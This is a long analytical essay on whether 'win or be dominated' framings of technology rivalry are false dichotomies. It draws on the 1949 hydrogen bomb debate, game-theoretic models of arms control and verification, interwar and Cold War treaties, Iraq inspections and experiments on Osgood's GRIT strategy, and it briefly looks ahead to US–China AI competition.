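# How "us or them" framings of technology competition gave way to limited agreements, and whether advanced AI allows the same

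## What an "us or them" framing is, and how to tell whether it is false

An "us or them" framing is the claim that a country in a technology rivalry must either win or be dominated. American officials reasoned this way about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and for the next forty years people in Washington and Moscow said similar things about nuclear tests, missile defences and the sale of advanced machinery. Over the same years the two governments made a series of limited agreements while competing in nearly everything else. They kept military bases out of Antarctica, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, gave up most missile defences and eventually let each other's inspectors visit missile sites.

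Politicians and company heads now often describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China that one side must win. Whether the two rivals can still reach limited agreements depends on what made such agreements possible in the Cold War, and on whether the same conditions hold for AI.

### The test

A false dichotomy offers two options when at least one more is available. An "us or them" framing of a technology rivalry offers only unrestricted rivalry or giving way. The third option is an arrangement that falls between these and that both rivals prefer to unrestricted rivalry. The framing is false only if such an arrangement exists and the rivals can keep to it.

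Both rivals have to prefer the arrangement, since a plan that appeals to only one of them changes nothing. But they do not have to like each other or want the same thing from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: to reduce armaments, to make war less tempting, and to gain an edge over the other side. The Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A government that signs to gain an edge still prefers the deal, though it may lose interest once that edge is gone.

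Whether the sides can keep an arrangement is a separate question. Each side must be able to detect cheating early enough to respond, and the burden of detecting it must not outweigh the benefits of the agreement. How long the arrangement can last also matters, but it need not last forever. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, after thirty years, and it would be odd to conclude that the treaty had never been an option.

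Sometimes the framing passes this test, and there was no third option. In other cases nobody tried, and a historian can say only that the claim went unexamined. The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb is probably one of these cases.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Several American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building the "Super", a weapon that would use an atomic explosion to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Nobody knew how to make one. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, called for a crash effort, and the commission asked its panel of outside scientists for advice.

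That panel, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. Eight members attended, and none would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They expected that once the ignition problem was solved, the bomb's power would have no upper limit, because its makers could keep adding cheap deuterium. They also pointed out that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

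The eight disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon, which they hoped would set an example. They expected that American work on it would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective a reply as the new weapon.

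Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, proposed that Truman call the hydrogen bomb wrong on ethical grounds and invite other nations to join the United States in a pledge to renounce it. They argued that the pledge would need no international inspectors, because any country that got far enough to test a device would very probably be detected by instruments abroad. If a country broke the pledge, the United States could respond with its existing stockpile of atomic bombs.

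The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) reasoned differently. They told the Secretary of Defense on 23 November that a Soviet bomb without an American one "would be intolerable", and that a unilateral American decision not to develop the bomb would not stop others from doing so. Two days later Strauss (1949) added, in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation.

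Even if all of this was right, it would justify building the bomb only when the alternative was for the United States to renounce it alone. The Joint Chiefs' two propositions do not apply to a mutual pledge that both sides can check, and their memorandum did not discuss one.

Truman made his decision on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. By one account he asked, "Can the Russians do it?", and when everyone nodded he said, "we have no choice." The wording is second-hand, from an assistant to Secretary of State Dean Acheson who probably heard it from Acheson. In a low-key public announcement, the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In a letter the same day to its chairman, David Lilienthal (*Papers of Harry S Truman*), he directed the commission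 to find out whether the weapon was feasible. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

### Was a chance missed?

In *The New York Review of Books* in 1982, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made the best-known case that the "us or them" framing of the hydrogen bomb decision was false. He argued that Washington could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear test explosions. Both sides would have continued theoretical work in their laboratories, and the Americans would have monitored the ban without inspectors on Soviet territory, using the methods that had just detected the first Soviet atomic test. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the options in front of him, but complained that other choices existed and "no one presented them to the president."

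That last claim is a little too strong. In November Lilienthal had sent Truman a memorandum from all five commissioners, which the State Department later published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. In one sentence near the end, the commissioners told him that two advisers wanted renunciation to depend on a matching Soviet pledge. Elsewhere they wrote that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test. Three of the five opposed building the bomb at that time. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, proposed approaching Moscow through secret channels about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and building the bomb if that failed. Strauss left the approach to Moscow out of his own letter two weeks later. So Truman had this information, but nobody combined it into a proposal or asked the staff to study one.

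There is fairly good evidence that the two sides could have kept such a ban. Both programmes depended on tests. Fermi and Rabi wrote only about how Americans would detect Soviet tests, but the Soviets seem to have been able to detect American ones too. *The Race Accelerates* (1996), by German Goncharov, a physicist in the Soviet weapons programme, quotes a memo by the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria that mentions the American test of November 1952 and was written a month after it.

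Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers' opposition had been basically right. As Bundy reports it, York reasoned that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to catch up, and their far larger atomic stockpile would have protected them meanwhile. This matters because a country can more easily risk an agreement if it could survive being cheated. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought no president could have held back unilaterally and then withstood the political effects of an apparent Soviet breakthrough.

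A ban limited to thermonuclear weapons, though, would not have covered powerful ordinary atomic bombs. Soviet engineers also developed one of several hundred kilotons, finished it in 1953 and never tested it.

Whether Moscow would have preferred the ban is much harder to say, and Soviet records that became available after Bundy wrote offer support for both answers. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by Goncharov, dates the order to start work on a hydrogen bomb to 10 June 1948, more than nineteen months before Truman's decision. That makes the majority's hope that American restraint would inspire Soviet restraint seem less realistic. But Stalin's government issued the order after the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over American design studies, which Soviet leaders took as direct evidence of major American progress. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, in *Scientific American*, gives the same explanation.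 The United States had no crash programme at the time, so Moscow was reacting, at least partly, to a race that it wrongly thought was already under way.

Soviet work sped up after Truman's announcement. Within four days a Soviet committee was discussing how to move faster, and on 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers set a test date of June 1952. The timing suggests that the Soviets were reacting to Truman, although they had already tested an atomic bomb successfully and might have expanded the programme that winter anyway. They tested their first thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a more advanced two-stage design in November 1955.

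Andrei Sakharov, who designed the 1953 Soviet bomb and later became the best-known Soviet dissident, thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as writing that Moscow would have taken any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and would have pressed on in both cases. Strauss, an American advocate of the bomb, had predicted much the same in 1949. Their agreement seriously weakens the case for leading by example.

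Their agreement counts less against Fermi and Rabi's proposal. Sakharov was describing a rejection by the Americans, whereas a mutual ban would have required Stalin to stop short of a test for as long as the Americans did. Since the Soviets were behind, or believed that they were, a freeze before anyone had tested might have suited them. But Stalin could have suspected a scheme to lock in the American lead in atomic bombs. Sakharov was a young theorist in 1949 and was not present when Stalin made such decisions, so his opinion is informed but not conclusive.

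Historians cannot establish from this evidence whether the framing of 1949 was true or false. The two sides could probably have kept to a ban on thermonuclear tests, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have wanted one, because nobody asked him. Bundy wrote that Stalin might well have refused, and that it was striking how little anyone in Washington looked into the question.

### Kinds of evidence

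The hydrogen bomb is a hard case to judge because one side kept far better public records than the other, and because the decisive event never took place. Other kinds of evidence have other weaknesses. Formal theory can prove that two rivals would accept a limit, but only under assumptions about what they want and know. Laboratory games let researchers watch real people choose, but usually for small sums and without a country to defend. Negotiating records contain what diplomats wrote with their superiors in mind. Field trials of inspection methods take place after both governments have agreed to cooperate, so they can't show whether governments would cooperate where that is in doubt.

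Testimony has its own biases. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) credits a few scientists with rescuing a treaty on underground tests. Gronlund may well be right, but she works in the same field as the people she praises. Regulators' files list the sales that governments allowed but seldom what the buyers did with the goods. When an agreement collapses, it is hard to know whether a better offer would have survived. Anything written about AI goes out of date within months.

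### Terms and episodes

Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. The least intrusive method is unilateral monitoring, known in treaties as "national technical means", which means watching a rival without its help, for example by satellite or by collecting radioactive dust from the air. On-site inspection means visiting the rival's facilities with its consent. An agreement that relies on unilateral monitoring alone is a closed deal, as the Fermi–Rabi pledge would have been. In an open deal, the monitored state also admits inspectors or supplies data.

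Governments often resist deals that require openness because access that proves compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. This transparency–security trade-off is worse for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, since an inspector may see commercial secrets as well as military ones. The hydrogen bomb was simple in this respect because the advisers of 1949 could find no peaceful use for it. Compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips) that developers need to train and run AI systems, is thoroughly dual-use.

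A carve-out is a defined exception that lets some exchange or trade continue under a general restriction. Track II dialogue means talks between experts from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. Safety devices are a natural subject for such talks. For example, a permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and a country has good reason to want its enemy to have one.

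The table lists the main episodes. The framing column paraphrases the fear on one side or both; it does not quote anyone.

| Date | Framing | Arrangement | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Keep the atomic monopoly or face a Soviet bomb | The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy; Moscow refused | An international authority with inspectors |
| 1949–50 | Build the hydrogen bomb or let Moscow have it alone | None; Washington never offered the Fermi–Rabi pledge | Detecting tests from abroad |
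| 1949–94 | Any advanced technology we sell will arm the enemy | Carve-outs in Western export controls | Licence conditions on the buyer |
| From 1957 | Contact with the other side's scientists helps the enemy | The Pugwash conferences, a Track II dialogue | None; participants made no binding promises |
| 1959 | Claim or fortify Antarctica before the rival does | Antarctic Treaty | On-site inspection of any station |
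| 1963 | Stop testing and fall behind | Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests | Unilateral monitoring |
| 1972 | Build missile defences or lie open to attack | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, alongside limits on offensive missiles | Unilateral monitoring |
| 1974–90 | The other side will cheat underground | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, with a cap of 150 kilotons | Seismic monitoring and some on-site measurement, after a joint trial in 1988 |
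| 1987 | Match the rival's missiles in Europe or submit to pressure | Treaty eliminating land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection and exchange of data |

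## What theory says about when rivals can agree on limits

Whether Stalin would have accepted a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests depends on how he ranked four outcomes: both countries hold back, both race, only the Soviet Union races, or only the United States does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, starts from rankings like these. Theorists can't recover Stalin's ranking, but they can work out which rankings would allow two rivals to agree on limits, and what else must be true for them to keep the agreement.

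### Two games

In each cell below, Washington's payoff comes first and Moscow's second. The numbers are arbitrary. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Moscow holds back | Moscow races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Washington races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

And this is the assurance game, or stag hunt, which takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone:

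| | Moscow holds back | Moscow races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Washington races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in what a country gets by racing alone, which is 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Washington gets more by racing whatever Moscow does (5 instead of 3 if Moscow holds back, 1 instead of 0 if Moscow races). Moscow faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. In the assurance game, a country does best by racing only if its rival races too. If each expects the other to hold back, both do, and neither has a reason to change. But mutual racing is also stable. With these numbers, Washington should hold back if it thinks Moscow is at least 50% likely to do so.

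"Win or be dominated" describes only the two outcomes in which one country races alone. Ignoring the outcomes in which both race or both hold back requires assuming that the rival will race whatever we do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assumed this about Moscow in 1949. They also argued that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable, but that doesn't distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt, because in both games a country that holds back while its rival races gets its worst payoff.

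Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual restraint to a race, but in a single round neither can hold the other to it. Repeating the game can give them a way to do so. Suppose the two countries choose every year, and each values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. Each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. Holding back is worth 3 a year, or 30 in total after discounting. A country that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards, for a discounted total of 14, so it does better by holding back. Cheating would be the better choice if the countries valued next year's payoff at less than half of this year's.

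This calculation assumes that cheating is detected immediately. If detection is uncertain, the chance of catching a cheater each year must be at least one in nine for the agreement to hold. That threshold is low because a year of cheating gains the cheater only a little. People who believe in the "us or them" framing usually imagine a race instead, in which one undetected success changes the balance permanently.

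### A model of arming and monitoring

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a race of that kind. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating whatever result their arming would bring. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a country that wants to prove it isn't arming can let the other side inspect it, and they ask why countries refuse.

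Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. (They get similar results when both can arm.) The two dispute something worth 1 per period, and each period runs as follows:

1. The monitor offers a division of the disputed thing, or takes costly action that ends the game, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The other state opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and accepts or rejects the offer.
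3. If it accepts, it decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm. Success is public and lasting.
4. If the attempt fails, the monitor may detect it at the start of the next period. Detection is likelier if the arming state is open.

Without a deal, the arming state arms and stays closed to monitoring to protect other secrets that would help the monitoring state in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the arming, which both sides take for granted.

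In a closed deal, the arming state holds back, the monitor makes more generous offers in return, and both go back to the no-deal outcome if the monitor detects cheating. Such a deal is possible if and only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,[W_n^B-V_p^B]$$

- $\delta$ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit next period.
- $\lambda$ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a period.
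- $\tau_c$ is the chance that the monitor, using only unilateral monitoring, detects a failed attempt.
- $k$ is the cost of an attempt.
- $W_n^B$ is what the arming state's position is worth once it has armed.
- $V_p^B$ is what it gets if the deal collapses, and $V_p^A$ is what the monitor gets.
- $S$ is the surplus from having a deal, $\frac{1}{1-\delta}-V_p^A-V_p^B$, where $\frac{1}{1-\delta}$ is the total value of the disputed thing over time.

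The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose, since the deal ends if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and the monitor notices.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so the total value is 10. An attempt to arm costs 0.05 and succeeds 10% of the time. The no-deal outcome is worth 5 to the monitor and 4 to the arming state, which leaves a surplus of 1, and being armed is worth 9. The temptation is then −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.40, and the expected loss is 0.09 + 0.81$\tau_c$, so $\tau_c$, the chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt, must be at least 38%. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the temptation rises to 0.85 and the required detection rate to 93%. If the chance of success stays at 10% but being armed is worth only 7, the required rate falls to 16%. In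 the full model, the no-deal values depend on the other quantities and would shift too, so only the direction of these changes carries over.

Coe and Vaynman call the minimum detection rate the transparency requirement. A deal that caps a country at a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than one that allows none, because one hidden bomb matters less when the country is already allowed a hundred. The Fermi–Rabi pledge would have done fairly well by this measure, since cheating would have been easy to detect and would have brought little gain.

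When unilateral monitoring falls short, the arming state can open up, which raises the detection rate. But the monitor may then learn enough to do better in a war or an arms race, so an open deal has to satisfy a security requirement as well:

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\,[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B]\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

$W_o^A$ is what the monitor would get by turning on a rival whose secrets it has seen, and $V_c^B$ is the arming state's no-deal value, again 4. The left-hand side is the sum of what the two could get by leaving the deal, the monitor by attacking and the arming state by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If that sum exceeds the total value, no division will keep both in the deal. With the figures above, $W_o^A$ can be at most 5.56. If the chance of success doubles, the ceiling drops to 5.06, barely above the 5 that the monitor gets without a deal. So faster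 arming makes inspections more necessary, but it also lowers the limit on how much the monitor can stand to gain from what they reveal before the deal fails.

How much inspections reveal depends on what is being inspected and in which country. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large and few, but the work of turning that material into a weapon can take place on any number of military bases. Inspectors also learn less new information in a country with a free press and civilian-owned factories than in a secretive one.

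Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections exposed nothing useful, rivals could reach a deal however great the temptation to cheat. This depends on their assumption that periods are short and cheating has only a small chance of success in each. Because the monitor learns of an attempt only in the following period, even certain detection comes too late to deter cheating once the chance of success passes about 21% per period, using the figures above. The assumption suits battleships much better than it suits a technology that advances in sudden jumps.

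Coe and Vaynman also write that without the trade-off "a deal will always be made", which is more than they prove. Their appendix shows that having no deal is always an equilibrium too, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. So rivals who could keep a deal are in something like the assurance game, and may keep racing because each expects the other to. The proof also assumes that both governments know every quantity in the inequality, but no government has ever had a reliable figure for its rival's temptation to cheat.

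### Warships, aircraft and armies between the wars

Coe and Vaynman use cases to test whether the trade-off matters in practice. Between the world wars the great powers discussed limits on most of their conventional forces but agreed only on naval limits, in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty wrote that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Spies might miss a small excess of tonnage, but it would make little difference.

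Aircraft and armies were harder to limit. Factories that made commercial planes could switch to military ones, and conscription gave France a large pool of skilled mechanics to call up for its air force. Inspectors could have handled this. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and British and French officials thought the supervision had worked.

But Britain refused to let inspectors see its own forces. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had sunk to a dangerous level, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

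The American worry fits the model well. The British one fits less well, because Britain mainly feared that France, a friendly power, would stop believing its promise of help against a German attack. A simpler explanation for why navies came first is that large warships were extremely expensive, so limiting them saved the most money. The treaties held down spending on these ships for over a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the limits.

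### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to confirm that it was giving up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Other countries' own monitoring could not replace these inspections. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Investigators concluded after the American invasion of 2003 that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, relying largely on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam's fear for his life. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also guarded him. The United States was helping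 his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore could not rely on a neutral inspector, which in theory could report only whether a state was complying. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

The evidence about Saddam's motive is unusually good because it includes captured recordings of him and his officials discussing the danger. Many scholars had thought that he wanted to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, but Koblentz found nothing in the records to support that.

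I find the further claim, that without the trade-off there would have been no war, much weaker.

This argument assumes that Washington acted mainly to end the weapons programmes. If it also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, even perfect inspections would not have satisfied it, and no arrangement existed that both sides preferred to conflict.

In their remaining cases, from the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made a closed deal possible in SALT I, the missile talks that ended in 1972, and that narrower inspections made an open deal possible in the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles. They add that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That shows the races were large, but not how much of the spending a milder trade-off would have prevented. Because they chose the settings, the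 cases also can't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome.

### When a weapon looks like a civilian product

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) covers every type of weapon that states have used in the modern era, to avoid choosing cases selectively. Its 24 technologies make up 29 episodes because some changed character over time. Almost all are dual-use, so Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A monitor needs closer access when the two versions look alike, and close access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

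| Military and civilian versions | Use | Examples | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits, with various kinds of checking |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Limits on part of the technology, some with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, artillery | Limits, with unilateral monitoring or restricted inspections |
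| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 | Almost nothing |

Space weapons became harder to tell from civilian spacecraft. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Washington and Moscow tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, but failed each time. Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon, and the Americans could not prove that it wasn't one.

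Vaynman and Volpe argue that worsening relations do not explain these failures, because the talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and the same two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979. This comparison is good evidence because the rivals and the political climate were the same and only the technology differed.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. The group in the table's last row has only five members, and one of them, biotechnology, is covered by a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention in their favour because nobody can verify it properly, but a theory that fits both treaties and their absence is hard to refute. Researchers also already know whether governments agreed to limit a technology when they judge how distinguishable it was. The two works that Vaynman co-wrote even give different explanations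 for SALT I. The earlier one attributes it to better satellites, and the later one to missiles that had come to look less like space rockets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the group in the last row, but this is an extrapolation because their data exclude components such as microprocessors. For technologies in that group, they recommend limiting what states do, which others can see, rather than what they possess. But a rival can then respond only after the damage is done.

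### Political uncertainty as an opening

In the model of arming and monitoring, each side knows how much the other stands to gain by cheating. Real governments have to guess, and Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that they are more likely to sign agreements when they become less sure of their guesses. She studies uncertainty caused by political upheaval in the rival country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protest.

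She describes two paths to agreement. Countries that expect each other to hold back often need no formal agreement. If one becomes unpredictable, they hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Countries that expect each other to cheat sign nothing until upheaval gives them some reason to doubt that expectation. They may then risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

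An invented example shows why the second path needs inspections. Suppose a deal is worth 4 if the rival keeps it and −1 if the rival cheats and inspectors catch it early. If there is a 10% chance that the rival will keep the deal, signing is worth −0.5 on average. At 40%, signing is worth +1, even though the rival will still probably cheat. Without inspectors, the deal might be worth −4 if the rival cheats, and signing at 40% would then be worth −0.8.

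Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so it overstates how often rivals of similar strength agree. In her 2014 dissertation, which uses data from 1816 to 2007, she found that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely after controlling for other causes. Her case studies include the INF Treaty and agreements between Egypt and Israel in 1979 and between India and Pakistan in 1999. But leaders change often and agreements are rare, so most leadership changes don't lead to one.

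Other research on leadership change is mixed. The World's *The leftovers* (2021) reports political scientist Robert Schub's argument that a possible change of leader can make peace more likely in some situations. *Same as the Old Boss?*, a study of strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007, identifies conditions in which uncertainty about a new leader's resolve leads both governments to take steps that raise the risk of war. The two findings are compatible, since an unsettled period could produce more agreements and more crises, but they make it risky to assume that upheaval is good for peace.

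Upheaval is also hard to separate from its causes. Clary, in *The politics of peace*, finds that economic crises push leaders to conciliate their rivals unless other powerful people in their own government can block them. Such a crisis may also bring down a leader, and the new leader could then get the credit for an agreement that the shortage of money produced. The strategist Colin Gray held that arms control must fail while relations are hostile, a view the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) endorses. Vaynman claims that doubt about a rival's hostility can be enough for an agreement, well before anyone is sure that the hostility has ended.

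## Laboratory games and the 1963 test ban: can one side move first?

Vaynman's argument leaves open how a government might make a rival less sure of its hostility. One way is to offer a concession first and see what the rival does. But the rival may keep the benefit and give nothing back, or take the offer for a trick, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have done. The American psychologist Charles Osgood tried to design a first move that would avoid both outcomes, and published it in 1962 in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, a title aimed at people who saw only those two choices.

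### Osgood's proposal

Osgood called the strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a small concession, carries it out and invites the rival to reciprocate in some form. If the rival does, the government makes a larger concession next, but if the rival exploits the concession, the government retaliates. As Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step should be small enough to reverse without endangering the country, but big enough to persuade the rival that something has changed.

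A 1987 essay in the Clinton St. Quarterly, a Portland, Oregon, magazine, quotes Osgood's ground rules. The concessions should come in different fields, including trade, culture, law and weapons, and the rival should not be able to predict them. The government should announce each one as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and keep making them for a considerable time, even if the rival is slow to respond or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. The last rule is the hardest to follow because leaders must go on making concessions just when their critics will call them weak.

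GRIT was more cautious than the unconditional promise that six of Truman's advisers wanted in 1949, because a government could reverse a step it had taken. By 1980 Osgood had ten rules for it, and Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear diplomacy, notes that they put much more weight than his earlier version on protecting the side that moves first.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested GRIT and some of its parts by having people play against a programmed opponent. In one experiment, 120 players faced a prisoner's dilemma with six choices instead of two. Some played against an opponent that followed GRIT, and others against one that combined GRIT with tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The combination did no better than GRIT alone.

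In another experiment, the opponent responded to players' penalties with equal retaliation, unequal retaliation or none, and then made a series of honest promises to cooperate. Players who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had faced unequal retaliation, and about as much as those who had faced none. The effect soon faded, presumably because the opponent never retaliated when players exploited its promises. That fits Osgood's rule that a government should retaliate if its rival exploits a concession.

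Games like these can show whether a strategy changes behaviour when everything else stays the same, a comparison historians can almost never make. They are a poor guide to how large the effect would be between states. A student sees the opponent's move at once, while a government may need years to detect cheating. Students also do not answer to generals, allies or voters, or risk invasion if they guess wrong. The researchers set the payoffs so that both players do better by holding back together than by racing, but in a real rivalry people often disagree about whether that is true.

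Critics also worry that GRIT cannot ensure that a rival who behaves well over small matters will do so when more is at stake, a point Bidgood attributes to the scholar Nicholas Wheeler. A hostile government could match the early concessions and cheat on a later, bigger one.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows when a concession can separate hostile rivals from benign ones. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested a version of this model in the laboratory. Two players choose twice between holding back and racing, with different stakes in the first round. A benign player has the preferences of the assurance game and gets 2 if both hold back and 1 from racing alone. A hostile player has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and gets 1 if both hold back and 2 from racing alone. Either type gets −1 from holding back alone and 0 if both race.

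Let $t$ be the chance each player gives to the other being benign, and $\alpha$ the first-round stakes as a share of the second-round stakes. When $t$ is below one half, these payoffs lead benign players to hold back in the first round, and hostile ones to race, if

$$2t \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

For reassurance to work when each player thinks the other has a 20% chance of being benign, the first round must be worth between 40% and 67% as much as the second. Below 40%, a hostile player does better by holding back as a bluff, so its restraint proves little. Above 67%, even a benign player will not take the risk. If the chance is 10%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. Because the range never disappears, Kydd concluded that benign rivals can always find a way to reassure each other. But a government would have to choose a step within a narrow range while guessing how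 much its rival trusts it. Osgood's advice to begin with small steps could fail because a hostile government would lose too little by taking them.

When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game, medium-sized first rounds worked best, as Kydd's model predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. Players stayed unsure of each other even after the most informative signals, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Low trust at the start also did lasting damage, which a suitably small first round should have prevented.

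Starting small can also have drawbacks. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) let one player choose how far to trust another over many rounds. In their basic version, a player who trusted nobody got 24. Full trust brought 56 if the other player honoured it and nothing if not, while a low level of trust brought 32 or 20. They compared this game with one that allowed only full trust or none. The chance to build trust gradually raised the two players' combined earnings in only one of four comparisons. In that one, trust paid the first player relatively little, and some of the partners were computers that always cheated. In the other three, most people were willing to trust fully from the start, and small steps either did not help or wasted time. Nuclear rivals surely resemble the one risky case more than the other three, so the experiment gives Osgood some support in the case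 that matters for his argument.

*Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, 2018) found that many pairs of countries also reciprocate. These pairs cooperated more steadily than others and were more likely to punish a lapse, but quicker to forgive a single one. This fits Osgood's mixture of retaliation and renewed offers. It does not show that a concession can turn a hostile pair into a reciprocating one, since countries that already get on may find it easier to reciprocate. Reciprocity can also hide motives. In the model in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a hostile state that expects a matching response has good reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals less about its intentions.

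### The testing moratorium of 1958–61

The Soviet government had tried moving first before Osgood's book appeared. On 31 March 1958 it announced that it was stopping nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower complained that the promise was in "bold headlines" and the exceptions "in small type". He went ahead with the American series and enlarged it, because he expected to stop testing afterwards.

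American officials disagreed about which side a halt would help. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all classes of weapon by the end of the year, which suggested that a halt would preserve the lead. The Defense Department thought a halt would hurt American weapons development more than Soviet development. Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, also opposed it. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) summarises Strauss's record of their conversation, in which Eisenhower replied that the Atomic Energy Commission offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future."

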